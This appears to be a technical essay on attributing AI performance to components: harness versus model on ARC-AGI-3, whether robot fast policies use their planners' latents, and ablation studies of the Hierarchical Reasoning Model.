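Rescaling the scores as odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) removes the upper limit but doesn't solve the problem. Going from no effort to max effort multiplies the odds by 3.1 in the Standard harness and by 2.4 in the adapter, so the two factors hardly interact. Going from no effort to *high* effort multiplies them by 2.2 and by 34, which is a strong positive interaction. Most of the difference between these results comes from the 1.3-point gap between 98.6% and 99.9% in the adapter column, which could easily be chance. These scores aren't enough to determine whether effort and memory interact. Harder games,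 on which the adapter runs also fail often, would be a much better test.

Costs have no such ceiling, and they also suggest some overlap. Going from low to max effort cuts the cost by 32% in the Standard harness and by 19% in the adapter. This isn't independent evidence, since a model stuck on a level probably keeps running up costs. But an overlap is plausible, because extra effort can partly make up for lost memory and so should help less when the model has kept its memory. OpenAI observed that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, thought less before each action when it could see its past reasoning, because it no longer had to work out the game afresh every turn.

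The harness itself combines two features, preserved hidden reasoning and compaction. At the "none" setting there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raises the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history, probably accounts for much of that gain. ARC Prize's table can't separate the effects of the two features because every adapter run had both.

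### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing baseline

OpenAI had raised the issue of memory in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. It ran the model on the 25 public games, where Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. With those two settings, Sol also produced about one sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the games are public, and ARC Prize's later runs of Astra are consistent with these results.

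The settings made the difference in the outcome of that game, but the ability to play was in the network, since the settings contain nothing about how to play. The easiest fix was to change two lines of configuration rather than train a better model.

Someone who studied only the model's reasoning could have missed this, because a model that has lost its plan can leave logs very similar to those of a model that never had one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used AI tools to compare two earlier models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each game, to find where the reasoning failed. Following that example, OpenAI examined some of Sol's attempts, and at first it also saw a model that "didn't appear too bright", before it noticed what the harness was deleting.

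Neither the official score nor the higher score measures the model alone, because the network receives no board without some harness. The Standard harness used for the official score is minimal, but it is still a choice.

The Standard harness isn't a neutral choice for this network either. OpenAI states that it trains its models with their private reasoning retained in the conversation, and with a summary taking over when the conversation grows too long. The weights have therefore adapted to having that reasoning, which the Standard harness removes. Testing the network this way is a run-time ablation of a co-adapted system. It measures how much the trained network depends on retained reasoning, but not how well a network of the same size could play if its developer had trained it to rely on notes, since such a network might write far better notes.

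To find out how the training harness shaped the model, someone would have to retrain it under the Standard harness and compare the two versions, as ARC Prize did with variants of the much smaller Hierarchical Reasoning Model. That would be very expensive for a model of Astra's size. The harness is separable in that anyone can replace it in an afternoon, but the network is still shaped by the harness it trained with.

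### The case for each harness

ARC Prize argues for a common harness mainly because it makes models easier to compare. If every model gets the same minimal interface, a difference in score can't come from one company's better memory software. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to cope with this setup.

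It originally had another reason, which The Decoder takes from the paper that introduced the benchmark. The test is supposed to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into software for a particular task. This is a good argument against a harness with built-in game strategies but a weak one against a general memory feature. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made the same distinction in his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

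OpenAI defends the production harness by arguing that people use its models with these settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so a test without them measures a product that hardly anyone uses. It also argues that no test can measure a model in isolation, because every result depends on the chosen settings, harness and prompt.

Results are harder to compare between companies if each company uses its own settings. Chollet concedes "a potential parity issue" but finds it acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported. The common harness has a parity issue too, because it is fair to two networks only if they depend equally on what it leaves out. A network trained with retained reasoning may lose more than one that wasn't. The Decoder also describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface without features that Anthropic's interface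 already offered.

The human baseline supports OpenAI on one point. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and AI systems the same procedure. Its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. In that respect, the adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is.

ARC Prize now reports both conditions as answers to different questions, which is sensible. The adapter score better indicates what a customer's system can do, while the Standard score is better for comparing networks, as long as readers remember that it also measures how well each network performs after losing its reasoning.

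### Several models in both harnesses

Astra's six effort levels all use the same network, so the shares above divide credit between the harness and the effort setting. Comparing the harness with the model requires running different models in both harnesses on the same games. ARC Prize has since published such results, which Faisal (2026) reports second-hand in *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapter score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the table below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists only one figure for the model, 97.72%. This is presumably the adapter score, since the model's Standard score is 81.2%.

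| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The models are 31 points apart in the Standard harness and less than 3 points apart in their adapters. Each difference in the last column is almost exactly the distance from the Standard score to 100%, so it mostly reflects how much room there was to improve. Google's has the largest difference, but that is weak evidence that its adapter is the most helpful.

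Which model is best also appears to depend on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness and trails it by 2.3 in the adapter. The 2.3-point gap is too small to mean much, since GPT-6 Astra's own adapter scores vary by 1.5 points between high and xhigh effort, but the disappearance of Fable 5.2's 10.9-point lead is harder to dismiss.

For Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, the Shapley values are 38.7 points for the harness and 11.5 for the model, with an interaction of −18.0. The Standard harness is the same for both, but the adapter column represents Google's memory features for Gemini and OpenAI's for GPT. Part of the 11.5 points attributed to the model may therefore come from the difference between the two companies' software. A clean test would run Google's network with OpenAI's memory features, but these preserve reasoning in a form specific to OpenAI's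 models.

The result also depends heavily on which models one compares. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, that compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. In the Standard harness, the newer model gains 54.9 points, and the adapter then adds 37.2. Calculating the effect of adding the adapter before changing the model would require Sol's adapter score on the Semi-Private games. If OpenAI's 38.3% from the public games stands in for that score, the Shapley values are about 58 points for the model and 34 for the harness, though these are rough figures because the two sets of games differ in difficulty. The model still seems to matter more between Sol and Astra, while the harness seems to matter more between two strong models of late 2026. TNW's headline is therefore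 only half right, because Astra would not have reached 99.9% in the Standard harness, but Sol did not come close to that score with very similar memory features.

### When the harness holds part of the skill

Other harnesses do much more than manage memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 on 25 games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a verified score of 30.16%. The Strands harness gave the model a searchable log of the game and let it write and run programs, of which it produced 734. Strands Agents also cites a claim of 100% for the same model in a harness by the chip maker NVIDIA. These are vendors' claims about their own products, and the 25 games appear to be the public ones, which developers can practise on. ARC Prize's verified score comes from hidden games, so the 70-point difference can't all be attributed to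 the harness.

The general effect is believable, though, because ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the research harness that Strands Agents based its own on. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The two are hard to separate here because Astra wrote part of the software that then shaped its next moves.

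Notes can carry skill from one model to another. Agno, another vendor, claims that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 with notes that GPT-5.6 had written while learning the games. If this is accurate, the notes are a module in the full sense, since they still work with a different network, and they contain much of the skill, which came from GPT-5.6.

The extreme case is a harness that ARC Prize built as a demonstration, putting as much human problem-solving into the code as it could. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* calls it the "Human Intelligence Harness" for that reason and lists it at 95.3% on the public games. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with memory and code execution, scored 5.2% on those games. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the skill is in the network or in the code.

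Testing on a new game can show whether the harness supplies the strategy. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness had supplied the strategy for the first game and had none for the second. The memory features in Astra's adapter do much better on this test, since Astra's 99.9% score came from games that were not public.

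Adding software can also make a model perform worse. ARC Prize (2026) recounts that Tufa Labs, the winning team in its competition for small open models, reported that hand-crafted tools made its model worse. Tufa's harness lets the model run Python code as it plays, but it also deletes the oldest messages, a practice that OpenAI blamed for some of Sol's trouble. The third-placed entry included software for generating several candidate moves and choosing among them, but its best run had all of that software switched off.

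## Two-system robots: when the fast policy ignores the slow planner

Unlike Astra's harness, the controller in many recent robots is itself a large neural network, trained together with the network it controls. *Helix*, an account by the company Figure of the system in its humanoid robots, describes a typical design. The slow part is the planner, and so the controller. It is a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, with 7 billion weights, and it runs 7 to 9 times a second. It takes a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a command such as "Pick up the desert item", and computes a *latent*, a vector of internal numbers. The fast part is a *policy*, a network of 80 million weights that turns the newest latent into movements of the arms, hands, torso and head 200 times a second.

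Each latent has to last for 22 to 29 movements, but the policy also gets the same camera images and body positions as the planner, and gets them more often. This lets the robot correct its grip without waiting for the planner. It also means the policy could choose its movements from the camera image alone, whatever the latent contains.

Figure trains the two parts end to end, so the error in the robot's movements also adjusts the planner through the latent. This training doesn't specify what the latent should contain. The company describes the latent as a summary of everything relevant to the task, but its article reports no test of what the latent contains or how much the policy uses it.

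### Why a latent is not an order

Unlike a written order, a latent, such as the numbers from the warehouse robot's planner, has meaning only for the policy that learned to respond to it. *OPENHELIX* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a robot that combines a ready-made vision-language model with a ready-made policy. A small network layer, the projector, converts the planner's 4,096 numbers into the 512 that the policy accepts. When the projector had its own training stage first, the robot completed the first task of a test sequence in at least 94% of runs. Without that stage, it never did, whichever of three methods the researchers used to train the planner. Both parts were competent, but the policy couldn't use the latent. A policy that starts from random weights doesn't need the extra stage, because it learns to use the latent from the beginning, but it performed worse.

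Figure lists "separation of concerns" among Helix's advantages, meaning that engineers can work on each part separately. This may be true of design choices such as which inputs each part receives. But an engineer who retrained the planner would probably have to retrain the policy to match it.

### What the latent carried in OpenHelix

Cui and colleagues began by comparing six published two-system robots. They could give few details about Helix, which is not open source, but the other five differ greatly in what the planner passes to the fast policy.

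| System | Planner | What the planner passes on | Planner's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | LLaVA-7B | The vector of one added token | Fine-tuned |
| DP-VLA | OpenVLA-7B | Image and instruction features | Frozen |
| HiRT | InstructBLIP-7B | Pooled image and instruction features | Fine-tuned |
| RoboDual | OpenVLA-7B | Action and instruction features | Fine-tuned |
| DexVLA | Qwen2-VL-2B | Instruction features | Fine-tuned |

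All five policies also receive camera images directly. The researchers followed LCB's design in their own experiments and tested it in CALVIN, a simulation in which a robot arm gets five tasks in a row. The score is the average number of tasks the arm completes before failing.

They first varied how often the planner ran, from once per policy step to once every 60 steps. Tasks lasted at most 60 steps, so at the slowest setting the planner ran only once and its latent then stayed fixed. The scores hardly changed, even when the object moved during the task.

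A frozen latent could be harmless because the policy ignores it or because its content never changes. To find out what the latent contained, the researchers looked for the words closest to it while a blue block slid to the left. These words named the target object, the action and the spatial relations in the instruction, along with some noise. "Right" scored above "left" whichever way the arm moved, and the scores barely changed over time. The researchers concluded that the planner mostly passes on the instruction and does little visual reasoning. Success falls to zero when the policy gets a latent it can't use, so the policy does respond to the latent, but it seems to use the planner as a compute-heavy text encoder.

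Another result appears to contradict this. Removing the images from the planner lowered the score from 3.45 to 1.77, which the researchers take as evidence that the planner does more than process text. But the policy alone scores 3.27 with its original text encoder, which receives no images either. The policy can therefore score much higher than 1.77 with a text-only signal, so the drop may come from a poor fit between the altered planner and the policy.

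To make the latent carry more visual information, they added a training task. Extra output layers had to predict the arm's position, rotation and gripper state from the latent alone, which is impossible without using the image. This raised the score from 3.45 to 4.01 in a trial of 100 runs, but the gain was much smaller in the full test of 1,000 runs.

| System | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
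|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With planner | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With planner and added task, 10-step delay | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| With planner and added task, 60-step delay | 3.44 | 2.20 |

On standard instructions, adding the planner makes almost no difference, a gain of 0.03 of a task. On reworded instructions, the gain is 0.30, or 0.84 with the added training task. The planner therefore helps mostly with language, where the small policy is weak. The last two rows repeat the freezing test, and the delay still barely reduces performance. The added task may have put useful information from the first image into the latent, but there is little sign that the policy depends on the planner to follow a changing scene.

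### Four tests of whether a policy uses its planner

Freezing is one of four tests that apply to these robots, and each can mislead in its own way.

- Freezing the latent: if performance holds up, the policy doesn't need updates from the planner, though it may still need the first latent.
- Swapping latents between tasks: if the robot switches to the other task, the latent carries the choice of task. This is patching applied to a whole run.
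- Changing the instruction in the same scene: if the robot carries on with the old task, the instruction isn't controlling it. The fault may be in a planner whose latent doesn't change or in a policy that ignores the change.
- Removing the policy's own camera input: if performance holds up, the latent carries enough about the scene. A collapse is harder to interpret, because the policy never trained without images.

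Most published tests use robots with a somewhat different design, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T. Their policy, called an action expert, receives the vision-language model's internal activity from many layers instead of a single latent. It has no camera input of its own, so Cui and colleagues don't count earlier versions of these models as two-system robots. The action expert can't bypass the vision-language model, but it can respond to the image information in that model's activity and ignore the instruction.

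### Same scene, different instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They first removed the instruction. Then they kept the familiar scenes but asked for a different task that was possible in each one.

| Model | Normal instruction | No instruction | New instruction: does new task | New instruction: does old task |
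|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |

π0.5 was more than four times as likely to complete the old task as the one in the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT has no separate action expert and did even worse, so the split into two parts can't be the only cause. The training data offer a simpler explanation. If a scene almost always appears with the same task, the image is enough to predict the movements. In the one LIBERO suite where all ten tasks share a scene, π0.5 without an instruction succeeded only 10.2% of the time, about what it would score by always doing the same task.

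When the experimenters removed the object used in the old task, average success on a set of new instructions rose from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So in many of the earlier failures, the model could do the new task but the familiar object distracted it. Where it still failed without that object, it may have lacked the skill.

The instruction does have some effect on π0.5's movements, and Fang and colleagues found a way to amplify it. They compute one set of movements with the instruction and another without it, and exaggerate the difference:

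$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more weight. This raised π0.5's success rate on new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8% without training, and to 21.7% when a separate vision-only policy predicted the movements without the instruction. Even at the higher rate, it failed more than three-quarters of the time.

Changing the training data addresses the cause more directly. *CAST* (2025) compares two models that are identical except that one also trained on counterfactual labels. These labels pair familiar scenes with different instructions and actions. When distracting objects made the task impossible to guess from the image, the model trained on them succeeded twice as often as the other.

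The evidence from physical robots is much weaker. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, describes a test with matched images in which the robot had to close a cabinet door instead of scooping popcorn. Astribot's two-system robot succeeded in 3 of 7 attempts and π0 in 1 of 7. Door-closing made up only 1% of the training data. More trials wouldn't have shown that the planner's latent made the difference, because Astribot also feeds the instruction directly to the fast policy in case the latent loses task details.

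### Swapping activity between tasks

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a model's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the model did another. In π0.5, they replaced the activity in two of the last layers of the action expert at every time step. The robot's movements then resembled the first task's more than the second's in 99.6% of comparisons, and the robot completed the second task in only 2.6% of 1,968 episodes.

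Activity this late in the expert already includes whatever the planner contributed during the recording. The swap therefore shows that the movement is determined by that point, but not which part of the model determined it.

The inserted activity also seems to encode places rather than objects. After recording the activity on a real robot arm, the experimenters moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the object when nothing was inserted, but with the recorded activity inserted it went to the old position in all 50 trials, even if that meant closing its hand on nothing.

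The swap had a similar effect in OpenVLA-OFT (96.4%) and X-VLA (99.8%), though these rates leave out near ties, which made up 60% of the steps in X-VLA. The effect was weaker in two other models. In GR00T N1.5, the rate was 57.0% when the researchers compared the model's output actions, but 6.7% when they compared the hand's speed and direction. In SmolVLA, a smaller model, they could swap the two pathways separately. Activity from the expert redirected the robot in 78.6% of comparisons and usually sent it to the wrong place. Activity from the vision-language model redirected it in only 25.6%, and the robot mostly stalled until time ran out.

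A different patch gives better evidence about the planner. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of episodes in the suite where all tasks share a scene. When Grant and colleagues inserted vision-language activity recorded in runs with the instruction, success rose to 80%, close to the normal 90%. That activity also contained information about the images, but a narrower edit, made only at the positions of the instruction's words, restored the right choice of task in four of the five models, while edits taken from the wrong task did not. The vision-language model therefore selects the task, at least when several tasks are possible in the scene.

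When the scene suggests a single task, a model can encode the instruction without using it. A probe identified the type of instruction from late-layer activity with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes instructions. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it still completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. Models differ widely in how well they perform without instructions. In the suite where the scene gives the strongest clues, the success rate without an instruction was 96.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, 31.6% for π0.5 and 0% for SmolVLA. These figures also depend on the set-up, since Fang and colleagues measured 56.6% for π0.5 on the same suite.

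In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments and measured how the predicted movements changed. Reversing a direction, such as left to right, had a large effect in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym. No robot moved in this study, so it doesn't show how often the altered instructions would have changed the outcome.

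The gradient estimate takes less compute than actual patching. Its results correlated closely with those of patching for GR00T (0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in some layers of π0.5, the estimated effect was almost zero, while the effect measured by patching was large. Anyone who used only gradients on π0.5 could therefore dismiss a layer through which the instruction has a strong influence.

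*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) finds that most of the influence on the expert comes from a narrow band of middle to late layers. In one model, MolmoBot, keeping only 3 of the 36 connections between the vision-language model and the expert left average success about the same.

### Making the policy depend on the planner

*DIAL* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) changes what the planner sends to try to keep the policy from ignoring the planner. The planner predicts the features of the camera image 16 time steps ahead. The policy receives this prediction along with the current image and has to work out the movements that lead from one to the other. The planner and policy first train separately, with the policy using features of the real future image, and then train together.

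This gives the latent a meaning outside the policy, which makes it more like a written order. An experimenter can compare the latent with the features of a real image. During joint training, a penalty for wrong predictions keeps it close to that meaning.

With 100 demonstrations per task, DIAL succeeded in 58.3% of simulated episodes. Three similar systems that also predict future features, but don't build the policy around them, succeeded in 47.2% to 51.9%. The researchers infer that policies in the other systems bypass the planner. Part of their evidence is that success was 49.6% without an extra camera pathway for the policy and 47.2% with it, but with 1,200 episodes per system, that difference could easily be chance. Better predictions or easier training could also explain DIAL's lead.

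DIAL's design also does not guarantee that the policy uses the planner's prediction, contrary to the researchers' claim. The policy still sees the current image, and training could teach it to ignore the prediction wherever that image suggests only one task. The researchers' best evidence that the policy uses the prediction comes from a test in which a real robot had a banana and a bowl in front of it. Although the robot had trained for this task on scenes with one object, it still picked up the object named in the instruction, while the comparison systems largely lost this ability. Since the instruction reaches DIAL's policy only through the planner, the latent prediction must have carried the information about which object to pick up. The researchers could test this directly by inserting the prediction for "bowl" while the instruction was "banana". A policy that depends on its planner should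 then reach for the bowl.

*Fast-in-Slow* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and merges the two systems. It uses the last blocks of the vision-language model as the fast policy, and two of the model's 32 blocks are enough. The fast part runs four times for each run of the slow part and receives its own camera images, robot state and 3D data. The merged system succeeded in 69% of simulated trials, compared with 61% and 55% for the earlier systems CogACT and π0.

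When the researchers varied the fast policy's inputs, it did worst with the slow planner's latent alone and improved with each input they added, so the latent didn't contain everything the policy needed. This test is the closest any of these studies comes to removing the policy's camera, but it measures how useful the images are, not whether the policy would follow the planner if the two disagreed. Running the planner once per four policy runs worked better than running it once per policy run.

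Removing the slow planner's own training objective lowered the success rate from 69% to 62%. The paper attributes the drop to poorer guidance from the planner. But the planner and the fast policy share weights, so the same change could have made the policy worse at producing movements. Ablating the shared blocks wouldn't separate the two explanations either, because it would disable the policy and damage the planner at once.

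## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a planner that could be replaced

Robot planners with billions of weights are expensive to train, so hardly anyone retrains such a robot without its planner to see what changes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) also combines a slow network with a fast one, but it has only 27 million weights, and a training run can take less than five hours on a single GPU. Several groups have therefore trained versions without the slow network, and these do about as well. When other researchers interfered with the slow network in the trained model, its answers got much worse.

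Sapient Intelligence, a research lab in Singapore, published HRM in June 2025. The model solves grid puzzles: very hard Sudokus, 30-by-30 mazes, and the tasks of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark related to the games that Astra played. In each ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. HRM solves all of these puzzles in latents, without writing out any reasoning.

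### Two modules, an outer loop and a stop signal

For every cell of the grid, HRM keeps two latents of 512 numbers each. The fast module, L, updates the latent $z_L$, and the slow module, H, updates $z_H$. Both modules are small transformers with the same design but different weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, intend H for slow, abstract planning and L for rapid, detailed computation. The update rules are:

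$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H + \tilde{x})$$

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the puzzle in encoded form. L runs twice while $z_H$ stays fixed, and then H runs once, using the result. One *pass* consists of two of these cycles, with four L updates and two H updates in total, followed by an output layer that converts $z_H$ into a complete answer.

H controls L by adding $z_H$ to the puzzle that L receives, so every H update changes the problem that L works on. Wang and colleagues designed HRM so that L settles towards a stable state within each cycle and the next H update pushes it towards a new one. This keeps the computation going for longer than in an ordinary recurrent network. Besides controlling L, H lies on the path from the puzzle to the answer, as in the transmissive view that Badre describes, because every answer comes out of $z_H$.

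The *outer loop* repeats the pass up to 16 times. Both latents carry over from one pass to the next, so the model can improve on its earlier answer. During training, the model produces an answer after every pass, and the training procedure adjusts the weights each time. The gradient stops between passes, so training doesn't reward an early pass for making a later one easier.

A small additional layer computes the stop signal from $z_H$, producing one value for halting and one for continuing. The loop can end once the halting value is higher. Training moves the halting value towards 1 if the current answer is completely correct and towards 0 if it isn't. It moves the continuing value towards the higher of the two values at the next pass. The signal matters mostly in training. In tests, the released code almost always runs the maximum number of passes, as Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out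 in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*.

### What the original comparison left open

Wang and colleagues report that HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. They credit the hierarchy, in which H "directs the overall problem-solving strategy" and L does the detailed search. When they replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer, the score fell by more than half. But the transformer lacked both the hierarchy and the adaptive loop, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

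Wang and colleagues also measured how many independent directions each module's activity spreads over. After training on Sudoku, the figure was about 90 for H and 30 for L, compared with about 41 for both in an untrained copy. Training therefore made the modules differ, but this doesn't show that the difference helps. They call the evidence correlational.

### ARC Prize replaces both modules

In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that HRM scored 32% on the hidden Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-1. The drop from its score on the public tasks was on the high side of normal, but ARC Prize considered the result impressive for such a small model. ARC Prize then trained modified versions of HRM to find out where the performance came from.

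For the main test, the researchers replaced H and L with one ordinary transformer of equal size and kept everything else the same, including the training data and the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The two performed equally well when the loop ran only once. HRM did better than the transformer with more passes, but its lead shrank as the number of passes grew further.

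Even that lead may not come from the hierarchy, because the comparison matched the number of weights but not the compute. Each module has four layers, so the six updates in a pass take the puzzle through 24 layers, while an ordinary transformer of this size has about eight. Ge and colleagues removed H, doubled L to eight layers and ran it once per pass. This version did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

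The outer loop mattered far more. In ARC Prize's tests, allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Using the learned stop signal instead of always running 16 passes changed the score by only a few points.

### Training with the loop and running it

ARC Prize had changed the number of passes in training and testing together, so the 13-point difference could have come from either. To separate the two, ARC Prize tested a model trained with up to 16 passes but stopped it after the first pass. This model scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

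Both models run without the loop in this test and do the same amount of computation. Only their weights differ, so the loop must have produced the advantage during training. If the loop doubles the score to about 40%, its total effect is around 20 points, and roughly three quarters of that remains when the loop is off, though this is only an estimate from rounded figures. ARC Prize gives no score for a model trained with one pass and run with many, so we don't know how training with the loop interacts with running it.

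A likely explanation is that the loop gives the model more varied practice. Each pass starts from the latents left by the previous pass and has its own weight adjustment, so the model learns to finish a puzzle both from a blank start and from up to 15 half-finished states. Ge and colleagues compare this to the training of diffusion models, image generators that learn to recover a clean picture from versions with different amounts of noise.

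The result applies to ARC-AGI-1, where most solutions take only a few steps. On Sudoku, running the loop matters a great deal. In a sample of ten random Sudokus from Ge and colleagues, HRM had solved none after the first pass and four after the sixteenth.

HRM also acquires much of its skill on ARC-AGI-1 before it sees the test puzzle. During the test, it receives a code that identifies the task instead of the task's example pairs, and it has learned in training which rule goes with that code. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out the 560 other tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the original. Because the weights already contain the rule, a planner has much less to work out during the test.

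### One network for both roles

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM; Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) keeps HRM's two latents but updates both with a single network. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports that TRM scores 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM. A model can therefore do very well on this task without separate weights for H.

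The 32-point gain is harder to attribute. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) reports that the released TRM for Sudoku runs three cycles of six fast updates each. With one slow update per cycle, that makes 21 updates per pass, compared with six in HRM, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. TRM also keeps both $z_H$ and $z_L$, so its score doesn't show that one latent would be enough.

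### Replaceable, but still in use

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran both retraining and run-time tests on Sudoku. In the retraining tests, they trained transformers with a single latent. In the run-time tests, they set the latents of the released HRM to zero while it ran. The scores below are the share of cells with the correct digit, a more forgiving measure than the share of puzzles solved.

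| Model | Kind of test | Cells correct |
|---|---|---|
| HRM as released | None | 81.8% |
| HRM, $z_H$ wiped at every pass | Run-time | 62.5% |
| HRM, $z_L$ wiped at every pass | Run-time | 62.5% |
| Looped transformer with one latent | Retraining | 81.4% |
| Transformer without a loop | Retraining | 61.9% |

HRM relies on its H module, since wiping $z_H$ lowers its score by 19.3 points. The looped transformer does almost exactly as well as HRM without an H module because retraining changes all the other weights too. When a model has only one latent from the start, training puts everything the task requires into that latent. In HRM, the weights of L developed alongside H, so L can't take over when an experimenter wipes $z_H$.

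The 19.3 points also don't mean that a Sudoku solver needs a hierarchy, since the looped transformer doesn't have one. An engineer designing the next model can leave H out, but anyone who wants to follow how the released model reaches an answer still has to examine $z_H$.

The outer loop shows the reverse pattern on ARC-AGI-1. Switching it off in the finished model lowers performance relatively little, but training without it lowers performance a lot. Someone who ran only the run-time test would have attributed little of the performance to the loop, because most of its effect was already in the weights.

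The retraining result is less precise than the table suggests. At four saved points in its training, the looped transformer solved 34.4%, 51.4%, 32.6% and 25.4% of the puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang use the best score, which they selected using the test puzzles, and they didn't retrain HRM for the comparison. The scores are good evidence that the two designs perform comparably, but not that either is better.

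As in the Stroop unit, the credit each latent gets at run time depends heavily on the baseline. The equal losses suggest that the two latents are equally important, but gentler tests give a different result. Wiping $z_L$ at a single pass never lowered the score by more than 1 point, while wiping $z_H$ at the last pass lowered it by 26.0. Freezing $z_H$ near the start, so that it kept its early value, lowered the score by 9.1 points, and freezing $z_L$ barely changed it. A frozen latent is out of date but otherwise normal, whereas a wiped one is full of zeros. Wiping $z_L$ at every pass therefore probably overstates its role, and the figure for $z_H$ may be too high as well.

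Run-time results can also differ greatly when the same design is trained differently. Rodrigues and Kang trained HRM twice from scratch on the same data. One version used the standard shortcut, in which the gradient covers only the last update of each module in a pass. The other used the gradient through all the updates in a pass. The researchers then broke the latents down into features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered performance by 1.59 points in the first version and 29.64 in the second. In both versions, removing 50 random features did about as much damage, so the most active features had no special role.

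### What the two latents contain

To find out what the latents contain, Rodrigues and Kang patched in latents from a different puzzle. On Sudoku, replacing $z_H$ at the fifth pass lowered the share of correct cells by 60.6 points, while replacing $z_L$ lowered it by only 2.3. With $z_H$ replaced, the answer moved towards the other puzzle, and the model even overwrote some of the given digits. So on Sudoku, $z_H$ contains a draft of the solution.

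The design makes this likely, since the output layer computes the answer from $z_H$. But holding a draft of the answer is different from planning how to find it, and the patch doesn't show whether H directs L. A better test would give L the $z_H$ from another puzzle while H continues with its own. If H directs the search, L's work should shift towards the other puzzle. None of these studies includes such a test.

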